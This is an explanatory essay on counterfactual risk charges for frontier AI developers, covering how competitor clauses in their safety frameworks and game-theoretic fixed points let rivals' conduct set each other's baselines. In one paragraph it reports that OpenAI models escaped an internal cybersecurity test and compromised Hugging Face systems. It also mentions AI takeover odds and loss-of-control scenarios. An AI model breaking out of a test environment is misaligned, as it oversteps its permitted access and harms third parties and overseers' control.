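# Circular counterfactual baselines when AI developers are measured against one another

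## Gross charges, counterfactual charges and the baseline between them

A counterfactual charge holds a company responsible only for the harm or risk that would not have existed without it. For frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, that means the difference between the risk of catastrophe with the company in the market and the risk without it. This seems fair, since nobody should pay for what would have happened anyway. But when that baseline consists of the conduct of rivals who face the same charge, each company's charge depends on what the others do, which depends partly on their own charges.

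No government appears to levy such a charge as of December 2026, so the sums below are illustrations, not estimates of anyone's liability.

### A budget of risk

A risk budget is a ceiling on the combined risk of everyone it covers. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring the risk of a single AI system, uses a simple one. An organisation sets the most risk it will allow from datasets, hardware and models, adds the three limits to get a budget B, and keeps the system's total risk R at or below B. In a shared risk budget, companies take the place of these components.

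The closest thing to a worked proposal for the AI industry is *How to pace the US frontier*, a tentative set of ideas from August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As an example, the group supposes that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task takes a year and a half at full speed, with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. It guesses that regulation could lower that chance to around 40%. With three frontier companies, the 40% target works out to roughly 1% per company per month, as judged by outside assessors with the access of an employee.

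In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) treats the risk of catastrophe as a monthly hazard, which is the chance that it happens this month given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard H corresponds to a total probability of 1 − e^(−H). Three companies at 0.01 a month each for eighteen months accumulate a hazard of 0.54, which is a probability of about 42%.

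Charging a developer against the budget means making it bear a cost, most obviously money, for the part it uses. Economists call a tax on activities that harm third parties a Pigouvian tax. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists electricity, carbon emissions and computing operations as things such a tax could fall on in AI, none of which is catastrophic risk. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes systemic risk from rapid frontier development among the harms that taxes might address. Developers could also pay after the harm occurs. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would hold developers of the most powerful models strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault, if they cause a catastrophe such as the death of 100 people or a billion dollars of property damage.

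The other two forms of charge are using up an allowance and incurring a duty to add safeguards, neither of which involves an invoice. Under a cap of 1% a month, a company close to its limit has to slow down or make its systems safer before it does anything else risky. The duty applies once a developer's risk passes some level, and meeting it takes engineering time, causes delay and loses customers. Every form of charge requires somebody to decide how much risk to attribute to each company.

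### Two ways to count

Write x for a developer's conduct, meaning the amount of risk its choices create, in arbitrary units. Weaker safeguards or a riskier release mean a higher x. Write t for the charge rate, the price per unit of charged risk. A gross charge covers all the risk that passes through the developer's conduct, whatever others would have done:

gross charge = t · x

A counterfactual charge covers only a difference:

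counterfactual charge = t · (risk with the developer − risk without the developer)

The amount after the minus sign is the baseline, β. AI companies call the difference "marginal risk" in their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts marginal risk with absolute risk, the total amount, and notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure.

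Older safety-critical industries mostly use absolute limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit does not change when a competitor builds a worse aircraft. One exception is a principle in European transport regulation that compares a new system with a baseline, requiring it to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

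An example from an online argument about marginal risk shows how far apart the two counts can be. Three developers, A, B and C, each have an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has a 10% chance of having made its system safe by then. The first to build such a system determines the outcome, and all three are equally likely to be first.

The chance that nobody builds the system is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. So somebody builds it with probability 99.2%, disaster follows in 90% of those cases, and total risk is 89.28%. Without A, the chance that neither B nor C succeeds is 4%, so somebody builds the system with probability 96%, and total risk is 86.4%. A's counterfactual charge is the difference, 2.88 percentage points. B's and C's are the same, so the three charges add up to 8.64 of the 89.28 points of total risk.

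A gross charge that assigns each disaster to the developer that reached it first would put 29.76 points on each of the three companies, adding up to the full 89.28. At an invented rate of $1 million a point, company A would owe $29.76 million under the gross charge and $2.88 million under the counterfactual one.

The missing 80.64 points are not charged to any developer because the risk is overdetermined. If B or C builds a system, the chance of disaster is 90% with or without A. A changes the outcome only when both rivals fail (4%), A succeeds (80%) and its system is unsafe (90%), which has a combined probability of 2.88%. If the developers are added one at a time, the first raises the risk from zero to 72% and the second raises it to 86.4%. The third adds only 2.88 points, and the counterfactual charge assigns that amount to each developer, as though each had come last.

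This problem arises when risks are large and overlap, not with counterfactual charges in general. If each developer's chance of building the system is 1% instead of 80%, the three charges cover 2.65 points of a total of 2.67. Correlation between developers makes the problem worse. They use similar technology, and if they all succeed or all fail together, removing one changes nothing, so each developer's charge is zero.

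There is a decent case for the smaller, counterfactual charge, because A controls only its own decision, and its withdrawal alone would reduce total risk by just 2.88 percentage points. A charge ten times that size might drive A out even though its departure would hardly help. Critics of marginal-risk reasoning reply that another laboratory's carelessness would not excuse an equally careless virus laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic. Whatever one thinks of the moral argument, counterfactual charges work badly for a shared budget. If each developer is allowed 3 points, all three comply while total risk stands at 89.28%.

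### Three readings of "without this developer"

The figure of 86.4% assumes that if A disappeared, B and C would carry on exactly as before, each still at 80%. This is the simplest reading of "without this developer", but probably the least realistic, since companies in a race react to each other.

Another reading assumes that the rivals respond to A's absence. They might slow down because they have one fewer competitor to beat, or speed up because they could win A's customers and take the lead. A further reading ignores the rivals' present conduct and returns the whole industry to an earlier state, such as before anyone could build such a system. The table applies each reading to the same example. The responses of B and C in the second and third rows are invented to show how much the results can vary.

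| What happens without A | Risk without A | Charge on A, in points | Three such charges together |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C carry on at 80% | 86.4% | 2.88 | 8.64 |
| B and C speed up to 90% | 89.1% | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| B and C ease off to 50% | 67.5% | 21.78 | 65.34 |
| The industry stands at an earlier, harmless state | 0% | 89.28 | 267.84 |

The charge on A ranges from almost nothing to the full amount, even though A does the same thing in every row. If B and C sped up to a little over 91%, the charge would turn negative. A's presence would then count as a benefit to humanity, and A would be paid for staying in the race.

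In a companion model of the race itself, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that how rivals respond when a lab holds back depends on the size of the prize for winning. When one of several equally matched labs holds back a little, the others slow down if the prize is large relative to what each lab owns regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is small. With three labs, the switch comes where the prize is three times that stake. Gan's main scenario is exactly at this boundary, where the response to a small step back is zero.

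Removing a lab entirely is a bigger change. In that scenario, going from three labs to two cuts the share of computing power that each lab puts into capability research from 50% to 11%, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. Gan assumes that the industry's hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs, so the entire 22-point drop comes from the remaining labs slowing down. If they had not slowed down, the missing lab's contribution would have been zero. Gan does not offer these scenario numbers as estimates, but they show that a lab's contribution can depend entirely on how its rivals respond.

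The earlier-state reading has the advantage of a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two main candidates: a "pre-AI" baseline, such as a world with only 2023-level technology, and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Nothing a rival does today can change the pre-AI baseline, but using it overcounts risk. In the table, all three developers are charged in full for the same disaster, so the charges add up to three times the total risk.

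### How the baselines come to refer to one another

The circularity is easiest to see with two developers, A and B, when each one's conduct is the other's baseline. If t is the charge per unit of risk x, A's charge is t · (x_A − x_B) and B's is t · (x_B − x_A). Neither owes anything if both create 10 units of risk, or if both create 100. To judge A's conduct, an assessor has to look up B's. But B chose its conduct with its own charge in mind, and that charge depends on A's conduct, which the assessor set out to judge.

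The circularity remains under the subtler definition, risk with developer A minus risk without it. If A's rivals carry on unchanged, the baseline contains their actual conduct, which they chose under the charge. If they respond to A's absence, the baseline contains a guess about what they would then choose under the charge. Only the earlier-state reading avoids this circularity, and only while its date stays fixed.

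A circular definition can still have consistent answers. Suppose two colleagues each resolve to leave the office when the other does. Five o'clock works for both, and so does seven. Mathematicians call such an answer a fixed point because the rule returns it unchanged. For charges, the rule takes a guess at everyone's conduct, computes the baselines, and works out what the developers would do given those baselines. If the result matches the guess, every baseline agrees with the conduct it helps to produce. Suppose each developer's baseline is the other's conduct, and each moves to its baseline. A guess of 40 for A and 40 for B returns 40 and 40, so it is a fixed point, but a guess of 40 and 60 returns 60 and 40, so it is not. A rule may have no fixed points, one, or several, depending on its details.

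An equilibrium is a fixed point of choices, where no developer gains by changing its own conduct alone. Driving on the right is one, since a driver who switched sides alone would get hurt. In Gan's scenario, three labs that each put half their computing power into capability research are in equilibrium even though the chance of catastrophe is 75%, because a lab that slowed down alone would be worse off by its own reckoning. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would lower that chance to 6%.

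Governments have so far avoided pricing any of this. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties. The AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies only as one of many possible mechanisms. Its more concrete plan, set out in November in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would limit the computing power used for capability research rather than limit risk itself.

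The choice of baseline still matters. A legislature that wanted a counterfactual charge would have to define "without this developer" before the charge rate meant anything, and in the example above that choice changes A's bill by a factor of nearly 500. Several developers also have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. These policies use a rival's conduct as the baseline for the duty to add safeguards, so a company that uses the permission lowers the standard against which its rivals may then measure themselves.

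## How developers' safety policies refer to their rivals

In a safety framework, an AI developer names the capabilities it regards as dangerous and the safeguards it will add once a model has them. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published one. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks refer to marginal risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In several of these frameworks, the developer's duty to add safeguards can shrink when a rival is careless.

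Other industries rarely reason this way. The closest parallel Williams and colleagues offer is research on dangerous viruses. One more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

### OpenAI's four conditions

The most explicit clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI calls a capability High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new one. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on four conditions:

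- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back this up.

The condition about overall risk has the same structure as a counterfactual charge. OpenAI compares a world where it relaxes its safeguards with one where it doesn't, and the rival's release is present in both. The last condition then replaces OpenAI's original standard with a new minimum, the rival's level of safeguards.

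Fortune (2025) took the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That follows from the text because the clause covers both High and Critical systems, but the four conditions would still apply.

OpenAI also takes its rivals into account in ordinary decisions about safeguards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group estimates this risk by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. It could therefore find OpenAI's safeguards sufficient partly because a rival's are weak. This would not formally lower any requirement, so the four conditions would not apply.

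OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause. The 2025 clause still seems to be in force. In May 2026 the company published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its chapter on assessing and mitigating risk has no competitor clause, but OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The 2025 clause may not last much longer, because OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new version among the items from 7 October to 9 November.

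### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but kept the argument that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry applies them. It may also relax the security around a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

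That is hard to fault for security. Securing a model is meant to stop anyone stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one that is free to download. Williams and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow comparisons with open models for security risks, but is less clear about other safety risks. Google DeepMind's wording may have changed since. The post announcing the September version (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) is marked as updated on 17 April 2026.

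Meta's test, from February 2025, is the most purely counterfactual of the six. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means that if two models on the market could each guide a terrorist through making the same weapon, neither is critical, because the attack could still go ahead if one of them were unavailable. The first model would have been critical only until the second came out. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

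They also point to a possible chain reaction. For models below its critical threshold, Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release them, which may make it more likely to choose lighter safeguards. Companies that measure themselves against Meta's models could then lighten their own safeguards.

The remaining two policies, also from February 2025, are vaguer. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to "currently available tools and information", including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search, which may or may not include rivals' models. Neither company says it will lower its safeguards if a competitor does. But measuring a model's danger by what it adds to existing tools means that a rival's release can make the next model look a little less dangerous.

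### Anthropic before and after February 2026

Anthropic has changed its position more than the other developers have. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it foresaw loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception considerably. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be "small". It promised that if it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

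That wording remained in version 2.2 (May 2025). In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with what it called a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026).

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and separately those the whole industry would need to adopt to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following the industry list unilaterally. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet both lists. The lists differ more for AI that can automate AI research. The industry list includes a strong argument that even users backed by the most capable states could not use the model, or a stolen copy of it, to become significantly more likely to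 cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is a set of projects on security, logging and testing, with no guarantee about the resulting level of safety.

Anthropic's safety policy used to let the company depart from a strict standard because of what its rivals did, but rivals' good conduct is now one of the conditions that would bind it to such a standard. An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's commitments depend on competitors. In the table, "highly capable" means roughly that a system could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

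| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Will it delay development if it falls short? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, now or soon, can make such an argument | Matching or exceeding those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes |
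| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

Comparison with rivals can raise or lower Anthropic's standards. Careless rivals can also make one of its industry-wide recommendations stricter. Anthropic wants security strong enough to stop the most capable plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and a rival developer outside that regime could be one of them.

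Neither of the first two commitments in the table applies if several companies are about equally advanced and one of them is careless. Anthropic says that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so, though that freedom is much weaker than a promise to pause.

In that situation Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by marginal risk. If it does, and it judges the industry's absolute level of risk to be high, it must use its regular public risk report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also cover the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report and then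 notify the board. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to say so when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution to the total is limited.

### The argument for taking rivals into account

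Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem, in which parties who each act sensibly on their own produce a result that none of them wants. The total risk from AI depends on several developers. If one pauses to build better safeguards while the others continue without any, it falls behind and, Anthropic argues, loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace. If this is right, a lone pause can make the world less safe, and the careful company's counterfactual charge should be negative because its presence at the frontier lowers the risk. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

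OpenAI argues more narrowly that a rival's unsafe release raises the baseline risk and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Safeguards are also expensive. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. If a safeguard no longer protects anybody, the money spent on it might do more good elsewhere.

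Anthropic's case depends on the prediction that rivals would carry on regardless. That may be true, but it isn't obvious. In Gan's model of the race, rivals slow down in response to a small step back if the prize for winning is large enough. In the summer of 2026, one leading developer, OpenAI, did slow down by itself. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. It paused one form of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in mid-August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It did not make any of this conditional on what its rivals did. The episode is weak evidence about longer delays,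 because two weeks is much shorter than a pause that would lose a company its place at the frontier, and OpenAI had its own accident to deal with. But it suggests that a developer can slow down somewhat before the least careful company takes the lead.

### What a company would have to know

Williams and colleagues agree that it seems reasonable to scale back safeguards that no longer make the world safer, but they doubt whether a company could tell when this was true of its own. The company would have to establish that the rival's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase total risk. They found no explanation in the companies' frameworks of how to do any of this.

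Developers find it hard to judge the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or not comparable with its own. A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them secret, a model's behaviour does not reveal everything its developer has done, and different methods can provide equivalent protection. Competitive pressure also gives a company that would like to cut costs a motive to believe that its rivals are careless.

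When developers use each other as baselines, a mistaken belief about a rival's safeguards can become true. Suppose that developer A wrongly concludes that B has weak safeguards, and weakens its own. B can then correctly observe that A's safeguards are weak, and weaken its own in turn. The public acknowledgement that OpenAI promises could help by giving B a chance to correct the error, but B could also cite it as a reason to follow A.

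The question of total risk has a different answer for each kind of harm. Take misuse, such as a terrorist looking for help with a biological weapon. If a dangerous model is already available, a second one may seem to add nothing. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for that to hold:

- **Awareness.** Bad actors know about the rival's risky model.
- **Low switching costs.** They can easily move to it.
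- **No complementarities.** Using both models together gives them no extra help.

They rate the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely. A made-up example shows how much awareness alone can matter. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and each tries only the model they have heard of. 80 of them try A's model and 20 try B's. A's safeguards stop everyone and B's stop no one, so 20 people get help. If A drops its safeguards to B's level because a dangerous model is "already available", all 100 get help. B's model was available all along, but 80 of the 100 didn't know it existed.

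Accidents depend even more directly on how many people use a model. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice or worsens a mental illness harms its own users, and they are no safer because a rival's chatbot is equally bad. The claim that total risk stays level looks even weaker for loss of control. Two models that each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control have a combined chance of nearly 2% that at least one escapes, because both are very unlikely to escape. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might interact and make each other more dangerous. The argument for relaxing safeguards works best in the narrow set of cases where the danger is misuse and the rival's model is famous, easy to use and at least as helpful to an attacker in every respect.

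Even companies that measured all of this perfectly could drive standards down. When each company compares itself with its competitors, the least responsible one sets the baseline, and a single defector can start a rapid decline as others follow to stay competitive. Standards could also slip slowly, through increases in risk that are each too small to notice. OpenAI included the condition about staying more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition stops OpenAI from lowering its standards all the way to the rival's level, but it could still lower them most of the way. When its competitors are careful, Anthropic commits to "meet or exceed" them, which is a slightly different rule. The difference matters once several companies follow such rules at the same time.

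Courts might reject the excuse anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine. Some legal systems still hold all the owners liable, because the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant would clear every one of them. A developer that adopted a safeguard and later removed it would be in an especially awkward position, because adopting it showed that the developer foresaw the risk.

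### Risks "unavoidably" posed by others

In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower in light of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Much of the argument depends on the word "unavoidably". Anthropic cannot avoid the risk its rivals pose because it does not control them, but the rivals can choose whether to pose it, and their choice may depend on what Anthropic does.

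Suppose that A and B sell equally capable models and that attackers use whichever has the weaker safeguards. Total risk is 1 unit if both companies have strong safeguards and 10 units if either has weak ones (the numbers are again invented). If A treats B's weak safeguards as a given, it concludes that weakening its own adds no risk, since the total is 10 units either way. B reasons the same way about A. Both are right about their own marginal risk, but the total is 10 units when it would have been 1 if both had kept strong safeguards.

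Developers are right to treat some risks from their rivals as given. Once a developer has released a model's weights for download, nobody can recall the copies. Future releases are different. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI predicts that AI with advanced cyber capabilities will "almost certainly" become available worldwide, as techniques spread and open models improve. Even if that is right, the timing is uncertain. OpenAI also describes the present as a brief window in which AI can give defenders an advantage over attackers. If so, a dangerous capability does less harm if it arrives a year later, and its eventual arrival is a poor reason to assume that releasing it early adds no harm.

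Critics of marginal-risk reasoning object that it leaves out coordination. A company that treats its rivals' conduct as fixed never considers an agreement by everyone to keep strong safeguards, which in the example is the only way to get from 10 units to 1. The critics blame the industry for making this calculation an accepted standard, though not necessarily any single company for doing it. They also doubt that the calculation would make the risk tolerable even on its own terms. With between three and ten frontier developers, a company's share might naively be a third to a tenth of the total, and even a tenth of an unacceptable chance of human extinction could easily be unacceptable.

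One reply is that developers justify their work by the belief that their presence improves the odds of a good outcome, as Anthropic argues, rather than by how little harm they add. But that belief also depends on a guess about what rivals would do in their absence, and every developer in the race can hold it about itself.

Both companies address coordination. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, and OpenAI calls for collective action among the leading laboratories combined with government intervention. However, neither company links these hopes to the decision to go ahead. Anthropic has to report on its engagement with other developers when it relies on marginal risk, but neither company has to show that an agreement could not be reached.

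Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors comes closest to providing that link, since it amounts to an offer to be safe if everyone else is. But it takes effect only if there is strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so one secretive company can keep it from applying. A competitor that made an identical promise would need the same evidence about Anthropic before its own promise took effect.

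## When mutual baselines have one solution, several or none

If two developers each promise to match the other, the promises alone do not determine how much risk either will create. To see what they do determine, let x stand for a list of every developer's conduct, and F for the rule that turns a guess at this list into what the developers would then do. The fixed points are the solutions of a short equation:

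x = F(x)

The number of solutions depends on how strongly the developers respond to each other and whether they respond gradually or in jumps. The rules and numbers below are again invented.

### Weak responses and strong ones

Suppose that A and B each create 10 units of risk whatever happens, plus half of whatever the other creates:

x_A = 10 + 0.5 · x_B

x_B = 10 + 0.5 · x_A

Substituting the equation for B into the equation for A gives x_A = 15 + 0.25 · x_A, so the only solution is x_A = x_B = 20. An assessor could also find it by guessing one value for both developers and repeatedly putting the result back into the equations. A guess of 100 gives 60, then 40, 30, 25 and 22.5, halving the distance from 20 each time. A guess of 0 gives 10, then 15 and 17.5, approaching 20 from below.

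The 0.5 is the response slope, s, which is how much a rival's conduct changes when a developer's conduct changes by one unit. Under Banach's fixed-point theorem, from 1922, F has exactly one fixed point if it always brings two different guesses closer together by at least some fixed percentage, and repeating F leads there from any starting guess. Mutual baselines therefore have a single consistent answer if every developer's total response to its rivals is clearly less than one for one. If a developer moves by 0.6 units for each one-unit move by either of two rivals, it moves by 1.2 units when both rivals move by one unit together, and the theorem no longer guarantees a single answer.

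Even a unique solution can be very sensitive to the slope. If each developer has a fixed amount a and a slope s, both baselines equal a/(1 − s). When a is 10, the baselines are 100 at a slope of 0.9 and 200 at a slope of 0.95, so an assessor who estimated 0.9 when the true slope was 0.95 would set them at half their correct value.

There can be several fixed points when developers respond more than one for one. For example, if each takes 1.5 times the other's conduct and subtracts 10, with conduct limited to between 0 and 100, there are three. If both are at 0, the formula gives −10, which the floor raises to 0. If both are at 20, it gives 30 − 10, which is 20 again. If both are at 100, it gives 140, which the ceiling cuts to 100.

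The middle solution, 20, is unstable. If A and B both start at 21, they move to 21.5, then 22.25, and reach the ceiling at the eleventh revision. If they both start at 19, they reach zero at the eighth. If A starts at 100 and B at 0, and they revise simultaneously, they keep swapping values indefinitely.

A charge on the difference between the two developers is zero at all three levels, so it gives them no incentive to choose the safest one.

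The example has a safest and a riskiest solution because its rule is increasing, meaning that when rivals take more risk, no developer responds by taking less. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that an increasing rule always has a lowest and a highest fixed point, provided that every collection of possible outcomes has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Conduct between 0 and 100 meets that condition.

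Let C be the set of all lists of conduct that F would raise or leave alone, and let u be the lowest list that is at least as high as every list in C. Because F is increasing, F(u) is also at least as high as every list in C, and therefore at least as high as u. Applying F again preserves that order, so F would raise F(u) or leave it alone, which puts F(u) in C. F(u) therefore cannot be higher than u, so the two are equal and u is a fixed point. The same argument with the order reversed gives the lowest fixed point.

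Tarski's result is attractive for policy because it does not require continuity, so it covers hard thresholds and yes-or-no decisions. It also compares lists developer by developer, so every developer is at least as safe in the lowest solution as in any other. If developers' rules all move together, a legislature can sensibly speak of the safest consistent outcome, though the theorem does not guarantee that the industry will reach it.

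### A release game with two equilibria

Releasing a model is closer to a yes-or-no decision than a matter of degree. Suppose that A and B each have a similar model ready. The first release, by either developer, causes harm of 10, and a second adds none because attackers already have what they need. A release earns its developer 4 in the same units, and the charge rate t is 1. Each developer's counterfactual charge is calculated with the other's decision held fixed.

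| | B releases | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −6, B gets 0 |
| A holds back | A gets 0, B gets −6 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both developers release, each is charged zero because the harm would have happened without it. A developer that held back would lose its 4 and gain nothing. If neither releases, a developer that released alone would earn 4 and pay a charge of 10. So both releasing and neither releasing are equilibria, and the charge is consistent with each.

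Which equilibrium a developer prefers to join depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks that B will release with probability q, then A expects to gain 4 − 10(1 − q) from releasing, which is zero when q is 0.6. A releases if q is above 0.6 and holds back if it is below. Each releasing with probability 0.6 is also an equilibrium. It is unstable, like the level of 20 above, because a slight change in either developer's expectations leads that developer to prefer either releasing or holding back.

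A gross charge of 10 on every release removes the problem. A developer that releases then loses 6 whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is that neither releases. If both released anyway, the regulator would collect 20 for harm of 10.

Under the counterfactual charge, however, the outcome with the highest total, meaning the developers' combined earnings minus the harm, is always an equilibrium. When A alone changes its decision, the total changes by exactly as much as A's own payoff, since A keeps its earnings and pays for any harm it adds. If a developer could gain by changing its decision alone, the total would rise too, which is impossible when it is already at its highest. In the release game, the total is 0 if neither developer releases, −2 if both do, and −6 if only one does. "Neither" is therefore the best outcome as well as an equilibrium. "Both" is also an equilibrium because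 if only one developer held back, the total would fall from −2 to −6 and that developer's payoff would fall by the same amount, even though the total would rise to 0 if both held back.

The same argument works for any number of developers with a limited list of options, provided they all face the same charge rate and each developer's earnings don't depend on what the others do. The second condition is a strong assumption for companies that compete for the same customers. When both conditions hold, a counterfactual charge always has at least one consistent outcome, but it may also have bad ones.

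Moral philosophers have met the same problem. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) examines act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other available act would have better consequences in the circumstances. His two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence the other. If both push, the world is worth 10 units. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth 0. Each agent acts rightly if both push, and also if neither does, because in either case one agent acting differently would have reduced the total to 0. Regan calls the theory "indeterminate" because both agents can obey it perfectly and the result may be worth 10 or only 6.

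He then argues that the best pattern of behaviour is always one in which everyone obeys the theory, although their obeying it does not guarantee that pattern. This matches the result for the counterfactual charge. But AI developers are in a worse position than Whiff and Poof in one respect. Whiff and Poof want the same thing and would choose the better outcome if they could talk. A and B each get 4 when both release and nothing when neither does, so if they talked, they would agree to release, which causes the harm.

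The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational, well-meaning agents who know that the other is the same will reach the best outcome without any explicit agreement, which here means that Whiff and Poof both push. Regan accepts that pushing is the obvious thing to do, but denies that act-utilitarianism makes it obvious. If Poof fails to push, for whatever reason, the theory requires Whiff to hold back too. A counterfactual charge has the same gap, because once B has released, for whatever reason, the charge gives A no incentive to hold back.

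The natural fix is to divide the harm among everyone who contributed to it. If both developers release, each is liable for 5 and earns 4, so neither wants to release, and the only remaining solution is that neither does. Regan considers the equivalent idea in ethics, which he calls "contributory" consequences, and rejects it with two examples. In both, a project needs at least 60 of 100 people, and anyone who stays out can do 1 unit of good elsewhere.

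- The project is worth 110 units and 99 people have already joined. The last person's share of the credit would be 1.1 units, so the theory tells them to join, although the project doesn't need them and they could be doing good elsewhere.
- The project is worth 50 units and 59 people have joined. The next person's share would be only 0.83 units, so the theory tells them to stay out, although their joining would secure all 50.

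The AI version of his objection concerns a developer that arrives late, after a rival has already put an equally dangerous model online for anyone to download. Under equal shares, the latecomer would have to pay 5 for harm it can no longer affect if it released its model, so it would give up earnings of 4 without making anybody safer. A counterfactual charge handles this case correctly because it counts only the difference the latecomer makes. It works better than equal shares when one developer's decision can't be reversed, but equal shares work better when both decisions are still open.

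Regan proposes that agents find out who else is willing to co-operate and then do their part in the best plan for that group. The economist Roy Harrod had suggested something similar, and a critic had dismissed it as either circular or self-contradictory, since each person has to know who is co-operating before deciding whether to. Regan argues over two chapters that the circularity is harmless. He also proves that a theory specifying only which act each agent should choose cannot guarantee the best result for every group that follows it. His proof is about moral theories rather than taxes, but it suggests that a better formula for each developer's charge may not be enough unless developers also have a way to agree on a joint plan.

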